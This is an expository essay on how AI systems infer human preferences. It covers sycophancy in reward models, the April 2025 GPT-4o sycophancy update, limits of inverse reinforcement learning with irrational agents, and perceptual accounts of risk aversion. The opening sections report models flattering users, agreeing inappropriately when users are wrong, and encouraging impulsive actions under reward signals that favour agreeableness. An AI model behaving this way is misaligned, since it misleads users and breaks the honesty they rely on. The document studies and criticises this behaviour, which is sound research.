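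The researchers could change the weight because it was visible. They asked models to rate the same poem or mathematical solution out of five, once for a user who liked it and once for a user who disliked it. Fine-tuning on responses chosen with a sycophancy penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. It also reduced the difference for arguments, which were not in the training data. The penalty also applied to responses that moved away from the user's opinion, so a model couldn't score well by being contrary. Some difference remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because the automated scoring of sycophancy was imprecise.

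Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, and the results were similar. The constraint works like a prior that rules out some values altogether, so no number of biased rankings can make the weight on sycophancy positive. But where the rankings favour sycophancy, that weight will usually end up at zero, which removes the incentive without adding a penalty. The bias could also return through the weight on a related criterion, such as warmth.

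A rubric can limit bias by leaving information out. In a second experiment, the researchers altered preference data so that more choices favoured jobs that matched gender stereotypes. As the bias increased, policies trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped advice, but those trained with the rubric barely changed, even without constraints on the signs. The rubric recorded whether a response treated men and women differently, but not which group it favoured, so the reward model had little information from which to learn the stereotype.

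All these policies learned from fixed sets of responses. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses and rewarding the best, so it could still find flaws in the rubric.

The wording of a rubric can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 attractive-sounding values because graders who applied them tended to favour sycophantic answers, then had a language model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony", for example, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, they trained one small Llama model with these instructions and another with instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests when the instructions favoured the value and in 36.9 per cent when they favoured its opposite. The gap had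 been 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500. The effect was modest, the values had been picked to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

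The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so its account doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

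OpenAI's tests also failed to detect the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released the update because a small group of users had liked it in a trial. That trial relied on users' ratings, choices and habits, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. If users enjoy being agreed with, a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

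OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials went well. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions.

Tests published in October 2026 suggest that developers can largely suppress sycophancy but that many models still show it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 but none of the newest generation. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent across models. The average rate was 34 per cent when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it.

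OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. In the 2026 tests, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the increase came from what the profile said about the user, not merely from the extra text.

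## Assuming that people choose rationally

Behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it, so different preferences can explain the same behaviour. Most preference inference systems resolve this ambiguity by assuming that people mostly choose what they like best. The visual system handles a similar ambiguity when it infers shape from shading. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can both appear as a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. Reversing only the shape or only the light would change the picture, so the visual system can tell bumps from dents by assuming that light comes from above.

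Kido (2022), in *Towards Unifying Perceptual Reasoning and Logical Reasoning*, works through the arithmetic for a disc that is dark at the top, showing how its perceived shape depends on an assumption about light. The observer starts out thinking that bumps are slightly more common than dents, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If light comes from above, the probability of looking dark at the top is 0.9 for a dent and 0.1 for a bump, so Bayes' rule gives the dent a probability of 0.88. If the observer assumed light from below, the likelihoods would swap and the dent's probability would drop to 0.08. An observer with no idea where the light was would learn nothing from the shading and stay at 0.45.

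### Opposite wants, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes any false beliefs, as a function p, so that a person with reward function R behaves as p(R). They define the reversed planner, −p, as one that treats every reward function the way p treats its opposite:

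−p(R) = p(−R)

If the reversed planner receives the reversed reward, the minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The table applies this to the earlier example of the driver who takes the long road home, although the motorway is quicker.

| Explanation | Reward for the long road | Reward for the motorway | Planner | Road taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the view | 1 | 0 | Takes the road with the higher reward | Long road |
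| Wants to be home early but has the journey times the wrong way round | −1 | 0 | Takes the road with the lower reward | Long road |
| Doesn't mind and goes by habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the long road whatever the rewards | Long road |

The driver who enjoys the view and the driver who has mixed up the travel times correspond to the bump and the dent. They have opposite rewards and opposite planners, so an observer who watched them every evening could not tell them apart. Yet a good navigation app would send the first along the long road and the second along the motorway.

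All three explanations are reasonable for one driver on one route, but the same kinds of explanation fit any behaviour. Suppose we assign a reward of 1 to whatever a person does in each situation and 0 to every alternative. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. The behaviour also fits a person who dislikes every action they take and always picks the worst one available, which reverses both the reward and the planner. It also fits a reward of zero for everything, combined with a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these explanations degenerate. Applied to someone who has lost their keys and missed a train, they imply that the person wanted this to happen, would have preferred any alternative, or had no preferences at all.

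Their first theorem is broader. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner turns one into the other, because a planner can ignore the reward. The theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem. Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless, such as a constant added to every reward. Others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. Watching more environments does not remove this ambiguity, because the agent may not be rational.

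The ambiguity can lead an assistant that acts on someone's behalf to serve that person badly. Regret is the difference between the best result the assistant could have achieved and the one it did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the maximum possible. Suppose an assistant must choose the driver's road, and one road is worth 1 to the driver and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. Choosing the wrong road gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 whichever road the driver prefers, and no other method guarantees a lower average.

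### Why simplicity does not select the sensible explanation

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability.

Suppose that the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour must together be nearly that long, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are hardly any longer, since each consists of the program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, so they are close to the shortest explanations possible. Simplicity also can't reliably distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, because reversing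 the explanation adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, including why anchoring seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in a study by Slovic and Tversky disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If such judgements depend on culture and circumstance, an explanation that reflects them contains information that the behaviour alone doesn't supply. The conjecture is plausible, but the result about reversed explanations doesn't depend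 on it.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and every alternative takes many pages. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as changing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers.

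Even in those languages, small differences in length could matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter explanation over its reverse by about a thousand to one. But the shorter one may not be correct. Reversing an explanation twice restores the original, so either could be the one with the extra minus signs. To design a language that reliably favours sensible explanations, we would already have to know which explanations are sensible. The objection therefore shows that simplicity can give the right answer in a suitable language, but not that it can replace assumptions about how people choose.

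Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is alone. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as to machines, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. People rely on a similar assumption when they see shape, namely that light comes from above, but this one is easier to check because they can look for the light source or touch the object.

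### When the assumed planner is wrong

Since a system has to assume some planner, it matters how much a wrong assumption affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for the standard models, which include perfect optimality and noisy rationality. Suppose that a person with reward function R really uses planner g, while the system assumes planner f. Given unlimited data, the system finds a reward function R′ that satisfies

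f(R′) = g(R)

The assumption is safe if R′ is always equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate use two definitions of equivalence. The lenient one requires both reward functions to have the same best policies, and the strict one also requires them to rank all other policies in the same order.

Assuming perfect optimality is unsafe under both definitions if the person's real planner differs at all. A model that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. Under the strict definition, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this assumption is safe only if the sole error is in the value of η, which measures how reliably people choose the best option.

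The person in the earlier example chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly in the evening, so the system wrongly infers that they care four times as much in the morning. They still pick the better option more often than not at both times, so the system will recommend the right option each time. But if it could secure the better option only once a day, it would always do so in the morning, even though the person values it equally at both times.

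The driver with the mixed-up journey times violates even the lenient condition, because they take the worse road every evening. Noisy rationality is the assumption that mistakes are occasional, so a system that uses it infers a preference from a repeated mistake and becomes more confident with each evening it observes.

All of the standard models can infer the wrong preferences if they make a wrong assumption about how actions lead to results or how heavily people discount the future. Suppose someone can have a treat worth 10 to them today or wait a week for one worth 15. If they value rewards a week away at only 60 per cent of their full worth, the larger treat counts as 9, and they take the smaller one. A system that assumes 95 per cent will conclude that the smaller treat is worth at least 95 per cent as much as the larger one. It might then choose the smaller treat even when both are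 available immediately.

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a similar result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, but argue that the worst cases are unlikely in practice.

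Hong and colleagues' proof of the bad case relies on the fact that the standard fitting method uses only the actions in the data. A driver might have a slight extra tendency to turn the wheel to exactly the angles that the system happened to record. A spike in the probability density that is 100 high and 0.0001 wide contains only 1 per cent of the total probability. Adding such spikes therefore hardly changes the driver's overall behaviour, but it greatly changes how well a reward function explains the recorded actions. For any data set, they can construct a driver who differs from the assumed model by as little as they like, but whose true reward is far from the one the system infers.

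Real people are unlikely to have biases at exactly the recorded points. Hong and colleagues therefore also consider people whose choices respond smoothly to their rewards. Roughly, this means that increasing someone's liking for chocolate never makes them switch from chocolate to vanilla. Under this condition, which has a technical version called strong log-concavity,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

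where c is a constant that describes how sharply the probabilities curve as the reward changes. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit. In simple grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the assumed model did not produce large errors in the reward, whether the biases were simulated or came from human players.

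The guarantee is most useful for a model that is already roughly right. Suppose the motorway is really worth two points more to the driver than the long road. Noisy rationality with η = 1 would then predict the long road on about 12 per cent of evenings. If the mixed-up driver instead takes it on 88 per cent of evenings, the divergence is about 1.5, or 150 times the figure in the last example, so the limit on the error is 150 times as high. Hong and colleagues also measure error in the reward function itself, and point out that a small error can become serious in a new environment.

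Another difficulty is that people who are still learning what they like may choose poorly at first. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person whose average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks toward zero. An observer can track this person's favourite option almost as well as the person does by assuming that the latest choice was the best one. But no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much the person likes the alternatives. For example, someone who has settled on thrillers and watches nothing else provides no evidence about whether comedies are a close second.

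A system can learn more about a person's preferences if the person keeps making the kind of mistakes that noisy rationality describes. Once the person's own estimates have settled, how often they choose each option shows how much they value it. A system that assumes noisy rationality therefore infers the strength of preferences from people's errors. If real errors have other causes, the inferred strengths will be wrong even when the ranking is right.

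### The same assumption in language models and people

Language models also have to assume something about how people choose. To test what they assume, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems from a large collection of human decisions. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

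They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with expected value, which is the average payoff of a gamble (here $5 for both options). When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. Among the models that reasoned step by step, the more capable ones generally predicted more rational choices, with correlations of 0.57 for the smallest Llama model and 0.80 for a larger one.

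Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61. Without reasoning, models sometimes ignored the probabilities in the gambles. For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning also raised the correlation, but it increased the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. Predicting that everyone will take the gamble with the higher average payoff can get the general pattern right while greatly exaggerating how much people agree.

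Some of that exaggeration could come from asking for a single choice. If 60 per cent of people prefer one gamble, the best guess for any one person is that gamble, even though 40 per cent will choose the other. But when Liu and colleagues asked models what proportion of people would choose each option, the results were similar, with only slightly lower correlations with expected value. They suggest that models may overestimate how well people reason because writers and editors have removed many mistakes from the books and articles that models learn from. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people do.

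Liu and colleagues also tested inferences in the other direction, from choices to preferences, using an experiment from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). Participants ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. Choosing X alone over a set containing A, B, C and D is much stronger evidence than choosing X, A, B and C over D alone, because almost anyone would take four sweets instead of one.

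Noisy rationality explains the difference. Suppose that each of the other sweets is worth 1 point, that the values add up, and that η is 1. A person who values X at 4 points would take it over the other four sweets half the time, and a person who values it at 1 point only 5 per cent of the time, so the choice favours the higher value by more than ten to one. If X is instead in the set of four and the alternative is D, the two people would choose the set 99.8 and 95 per cent of the time, so the choice is almost no evidence of how much a person values X. Jern and colleagues built a Bayesian model on this basis, and its rankings correlated with people's at 0.98.

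When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. The correlation was 0.87 in another version, where the sweets were replaced by electric shocks and choosing meant accepting the least bad set. People's rankings also followed the Bayesian model less closely in that version, and GPT-4o's rankings agreed better with people's than with the model's. GPT-4o may therefore share some of people's shortcuts as well as their general assumption.

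These results don't show that people expect others to be perfectly rational. The model that fits people's rankings allows for random errors, and in another experiment Jern and colleagues found that participants did not expect perfect choices. Liu and colleagues also did not ask people to predict choices between the same gambles they gave the language models. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others' choices to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are. This error is in the same direction as GPT-4o's, but its size could be quite different.

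Human checking is less useful when the checker shares the system's assumption. Suppose a system misinterprets 20 of every 100 choices between two options, and a human checker also misinterprets 20. If their errors are independent, the checker will disagree with about 16 of the system's 20 mistakes. If both make the same errors for the same reason, the checker will approve all 20. Their perfect agreement could then look like evidence of accuracy, when it shows only that they reason alike. There were no correct answers for the 47 rankings, so a correlation of 0.97 measures only agreement.

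Training on human ratings could pass on to a model the raters' assumption that people choose rationally. To both the model and the raters, someone who keeps skipping the gym would seem not to care about exercise. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend treating agreement with people's expectations and agreement with people's behaviour as separate goals.

Liu and colleagues ran their tests on preferences in April and May 2024, and language models have changed a great deal since then. Later studies cast doubt on the idea that more capable models are simply more rational. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a practical matter. On average, the models chose the premium version more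 than twice as often when the purchase was presented as a treat.

People show a similar shift, and one theory is that they pay more attention to quality and less to price when they buy something for pleasure. In the ten models where Sun and colleagues could measure attention to price and quality, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt changed in both of the ways that the theory predicts. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect of the wording. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that among older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the larger and more advanced ones gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, but more human-like and less rational answers to questions about preferences.

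Both studies tested the models' own choices. A model could choose irrationally and still expect people to be rational, as people apparently do, so neither result shows whether current models still overestimate human rationality. A direct test would repeat the gambling predictions with current models and ask people to predict the same choices. If people made the same errors as the models, a human reviewer would be poor at catching them.

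### What could correct the assumption

In vision, direct evidence about the light easily overrides the assumption that light comes from above. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, describes an experiment in which barely visible cues, such as low-contrast shadows, overrode it. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, found that an external light could affect the apparent shape of a shaded picture even when something blocked the light from reaching the picture. These cues change how people interpret a particular scene, but changing the assumption itself takes longer.

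*Re-learning the light source prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004) describes an experiment that used touch to change the direction from which people assume light comes. People looked at shaded discs with one eye while a device let them feel each disc as a bump or a dent. The shapes they felt were consistent with light from 30° to one side of the direction they had originally assumed. When they later judged shapes by eye alone, their assumed light direction had shifted toward the new one. The shift also affected their judgements of lightness in a separate task, so they had not merely memorised which discs felt like bumps.

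A later experiment suggests that being wrong is important to the learning. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, had one group learn from touch alone, while another touched the discs and saw them in depth with both eyes. The second group had more information but learned much less. They could see the true shape from the start, so touch never contradicted what they saw. A third group touched nothing and saw the discs flat at first, then intermittently in depth. They had to revise their first impressions, and they learned as much as the group that used touch alone.

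The new assumption was still detectable in people several days later, although the light they saw in everyday life presumably came mostly from above. The researchers think people had learned a separate assumption for the laboratory. Such learning may also be limited to certain tasks. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* reports that similar training changed the assumed light direction when people judged shapes but not when they searched for one shape among others.

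Touch can correct the assumption about light because it reveals the shape independently. The equivalent for preferences would be to observe people whose rewards are already known, and so learn how they turn rewards into behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network on examples that pair behaviour with its true reward. The network never builds an explicit planner. It learns to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, by minimising

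average of (predicted reward − true reward)²

The best prediction by this measure is the average reward among everyone who behaved the same way. Suppose 70 of every 100 drivers on the long road enjoy the view and 30 have mixed up the journey times. With the rewards from the table, the best prediction for the long road is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The prediction is the same for both kinds of driver, but it reflects how common each kind is and doesn't require us to assume that either is rational.

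Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions and with enough data, their method does as well as any method could. It came close to the highest possible score on an earlier test of inference from irrational behaviour. On simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

The guarantee holds only if the people in the training data resemble the people the system will later serve, both in what they want and in how they plan. In a town where only 20 per cent of the drivers on the long road enjoy the view, the correct average would be −0.6, but a system trained in the first town would still predict 0.4.

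Known rewards are also hard to obtain. Researchers can pay people to pursue a goal, but the goal they choose affects which mistakes they see. If they pay the mixed-up driver £10 to take the motorway, the driver will take it and look rational. If they pay £10 for getting home early, the driver will take the long road and reveal the false belief. A network trained only on the first kind of payment would learn nothing about this mistake. People may also plan differently for money in an experiment than for their own reasons at home, just as they seem to assume one thing about light in the laboratory and another everywhere else.

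This approach therefore still needs normative assumptions, but they are weaker than assuming that people are generally rational. Researchers must assume that people wanted the reward on offer, and that they plan in a similar way when nobody has set their goals. The first assumption is sometimes hard to doubt. Schwarzer and colleagues mention a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. Under this assumption, a person who keeps hitting them is evidently a poor driver, rather than a skilled one who enjoys collisions.

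The experiments with touch suggest that written descriptions of each person's goal in the training data could cause a problem. A network could read the reward from the description and learn little about behaviour, like the people who could see the true shapes all along. Researchers could check this by training one network with all the descriptions and another with some left out, then comparing how well each infers rewards from behaviour alone.

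Training on people's choices can improve predictions of behaviour without any known rewards. According to Liu and colleagues, Binz and Schulz trained a language model on the same collection of gambles, and it predicted people's choices about as well as simple models built for the purpose. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even perfect predictions would not separate what people want from the mistakes they make. The reward is not fully known even for gambles, where nearly everyone prefers more money to less, because someone who turns down the gamble with the higher average payoff may dislike risk or may have misjudged the odds.

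## Caution about gambles as preference or misperception

People often choose $10 for certain over a 50 per cent chance of $22, although the gamble pays $11 on average. They may prefer safety, or they may have misjudged how the two amounts compare. If they misjudged, the illusion is theirs, and a system inferring their preferences from the choice could treat that error as a preference for safety.

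Economists usually explain caution by saying that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. That makes sense for large sums, but winning or losing $12 hardly changes anyone's wealth, so people should judge small gambles almost entirely by their average payoff. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) offers a perceptual explanation instead.

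### Amounts of money as noisy signals

People can judge roughly how many dots are in a cloud without counting them, and their errors grow in proportion to the number of dots. Khaw and colleagues propose that people use the same rough sense of number to weigh a gamble, even when the amounts are printed in front of them. The imprecision matters for difficult comparisons, such as whether a 58 per cent chance of $31.40 is better than a certain $15.70. Khaw and colleagues don't suggest that people misread the digits or would take $20 over $22.

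In their model, an amount X produces an internal signal equal to log X plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν. The person also has a prior over the logarithms of the amounts on offer, with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the amount is then proportional to exp(w × signal), where

w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

This is the same weight as in the listener's estimate of where a sound comes from, applied to logarithms. The person takes a chance p of winning X over a certain amount C if p times the estimate of X is greater than the estimate of C. Because the signals are noisy, the choice varies from one occasion to the next:

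P(gamble) = Φ((log(X/C) − log(1/p)/w) / (√2 ν))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The person accepts half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/w)

With perfect perception, w is 1 and this is the fair ratio, 1/p. Any noise makes w smaller, so the prize has to be better than fair.

If σ is 0.4 and ν is 0.2, then w is 0.8. Ignoring random scatter, $20 seems only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as large as $10, so a 50 per cent chance of it seems worth 13 per cent less than a certain $10. The prize has to reach $23.78 before the person accepts half the time, and they accept a 50 per cent chance of $22 only 39 per cent of the time. Yet this person values every dollar equally and wants only to win as much as possible on average. As with the listener, the bias reduces the average loss from errors if the prior is accurate.

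The same bias makes people look reckless about losses. Losing $20 also seems only 1.74 times as bad as losing $10, so a 50 per cent chance of losing $20 seems better than a certain loss of $10. People do tend to avoid risks with such gains and take them with such losses, and the model explains both tendencies without assuming that people like or dislike risk itself.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University. Each student made several hundred choices between a guaranteed amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of a prize worth one to four times as much. They used awkward numbers to discourage exact arithmetic and repeated each choice in random order to see how consistent the students were.

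The model depends only on the ratio of the two amounts, so doubling both should not change people's choices. This was nearly true, except that the size of the prize affected choices less at the highest certain amount. If caution came from the declining value of extra wealth, it should have faded as the amounts got smaller. The model also fitted the choices better than two standard models with the same number of free parameters, in which people have a real taste for safety and make random errors.

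Differences between people provide better evidence. In the standard models, how random someone's choices are is unrelated to how cautious they are, but in the noisy-signal model both depend on ν. The students who chose less consistently were generally more cautious. In a replication by Garcia and colleagues, people who were less precise at comparing numbers of items also made more random and more cautious choices about gambles, a link that a preference for safety doesn't obviously explain.

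The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that people simply accepted the better half of the gambles. The fair ratio was 1/0.58, or 1.72, but the middle one of the nine ratios on offer was 2, so someone who did this would look cautious at every level of stakes. Stakes may also matter more than this experiment suggests. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, a later study by Khaw, Li and Woodford, people said how much they would pay for a lottery, and the size of the prize affected both the strength and the direction of their apparent attitude to risk.

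### Inferring a taste for safety

An observer who assumes that people perceive amounts accurately has to explain the same choices by how much people value money. In the example, the person seems to value x dollars at x^0.8, which would make a 50 per cent chance of $23.78 as good as a certain $10. Assuming noisy rationality doesn't prevent this mistake, because here the noise also shifts the point at which the person accepts the gamble half the time.

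Suppose an assistant relies on this inference to make 100 separate choices for the person between $10 and a 50 per cent chance of $22. It takes the $10 every time, for a total of $1,000. Choosing for themselves, the person would have gambled about 39 times and ended up with about $1,039 on average. An assistant that knew they cared only about the money would have gambled every time, for an average of $1,100 and an 82 per cent chance of getting more than $1,000. The first assistant does worse than the person because it removes the randomness from their choices but keeps the bias. If the person really disliked the suspense of each gamble, taking the $10 every time could be right, and their recorded choices would fit that explanation almost as well.

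The error can become absurd when a system applies what it learned from small sums to large ones, as the economist Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000. One common model, exponential utility, assumes that a person's caution about a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. Fitted to the same choices, it implies that the person would rather have $26 for certain than a 50 per cent chance of any sum, even a billion dollars. If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20 points, an assistant using this model to invest the person's savings would put about $46 into shares and keep the rest in cash, however much they had.

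### Boxes of money without risk

If people misjudge the value of gambles because the amounts are hard to weigh up, they should make similar errors when there is no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 each and ten contained nothing. A lottery paid the contents of one box opened at random, while what Oprea calls a mirror paid the average of all the boxes, which for this set was $22.50 for certain. Valuing this mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever a person thinks of risk.

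As is usual with lotteries, the 184 people in the main experiment overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. They made almost the same errors with the mirrors, about 97 per cent as strongly. They also seemed to give losses extra weight in the mirrors, about 80 per cent as much as in the lotteries. People who showed more of these errors in one task tended to show more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much apparent taste for risk or safety comes from the difficulty of working out what complicated things are worth.

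This fits the noisy-signal model, whose formula would not change if the person received p times X for certain. The basic model predicts caution about gains at every probability. But an extended version, in which people also perceive probabilities imprecisely, can explain why they overvalue small chances.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu soon challenged Oprea's conclusion, and Data Colada, a blog about research methods, summarises their case. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, but valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern. About 21 per cent of all participants also gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

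Careless answers can produce the pattern by themselves. Suppose four people in five value every mirror correctly, and the fifth picks an amount at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The mean valuation is then $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. The group seems to overvalue the first mirror and undervalue the second, although the median valuation is correct for both.

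In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that medians hide real errors. Even people who made no mistakes on the comprehension questions misvalued the mirrors on average, and about three-quarters of their errors were in the usual direction. The correlation between the two tasks was also about as strong in this group. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that people's error rate fell by more than half as they worked through them.

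These replies don't rule out carelessness. In the example, a random answer about the mirror worth $2.50 is too high nine times out of ten, and people who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with lotteries too. Oprea would count some of this carelessness as support for his view, because he thinks people take shortcuts to avoid the effort of valuing things properly. The two sides agree that such errors can look like attitudes to risk, but disagree about how common the errors are outside this experiment.

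Simple choices between two options are less vulnerable to this problem, because random answers push the results toward an even split. In the experiment by Khaw and colleagues, random button presses would have made choices less consistent but would not have changed the ratio at which people accepted half the time. Experiments with two-option choices have produced conflicting results for mirrors. According to Data Colada, Wu found that people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which choices about mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical.

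Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the same errors can occur without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between gambles. Kahneman and Tversky, who introduced the theory in 1979, drew on how people perceive brightness and temperature, and they acknowledged that choices of this kind could have unacceptable consequences. Some of the dispute is about the word "preference". Wakker points out that Oprea uses it only for what would really serve a person's welfare, while economists usually use it for whatever people choose.

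Despite these criticisms, the finding still stands that people make errors resembling attitudes to risk even in tasks that involve no risk. But the criticisms do refute the claim that people treat lotteries and mirrors alike, at least for those who understood the instructions. Oprea says he never meant that claim as a general rule. Nobody yet knows how much of people's ordinary caution about gambles is error. Those who valued mirrors correctly but lotteries differently may have had a real attitude to risk. They could also have misjudged how much the risk mattered to them, which a mirror doesn't require them to judge because arithmetic gives its exact value.

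### Whether there is a preference to be wrong about

A radar gun can check someone's estimate of a car's speed, and arithmetic can check their valuation of a gamble's deterministic mirror, which pays the gamble's expected value with certainty. There is no such check on how much someone prefers $10 to a chance of $22, and researchers disagree about whether such a preference exists apart from the answers people give.

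Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from their mistakes. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three cases in which one detail changes how much people offer for some chocolates. In the first, the detail is the last two digits of their social security number, which they think of before naming a price. In the second, they offer less because the seller is rude, and in the third, because the chocolates taste disgusting. Almost everyone would call the first a bias and the third a preference, but people would disagree about the second.

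Caution about gambles could be an error, a reasonable preference, or something harder to classify. Someone who underestimates how much larger $22 is than $10 has made an error, like the people influenced by the digits. Someone who needs the $10 for a bus fare home has a good reason for their preference, like the people who dislike the taste of the chocolates. Dislike of waiting for the result is harder to classify, like the reaction to the rude seller.

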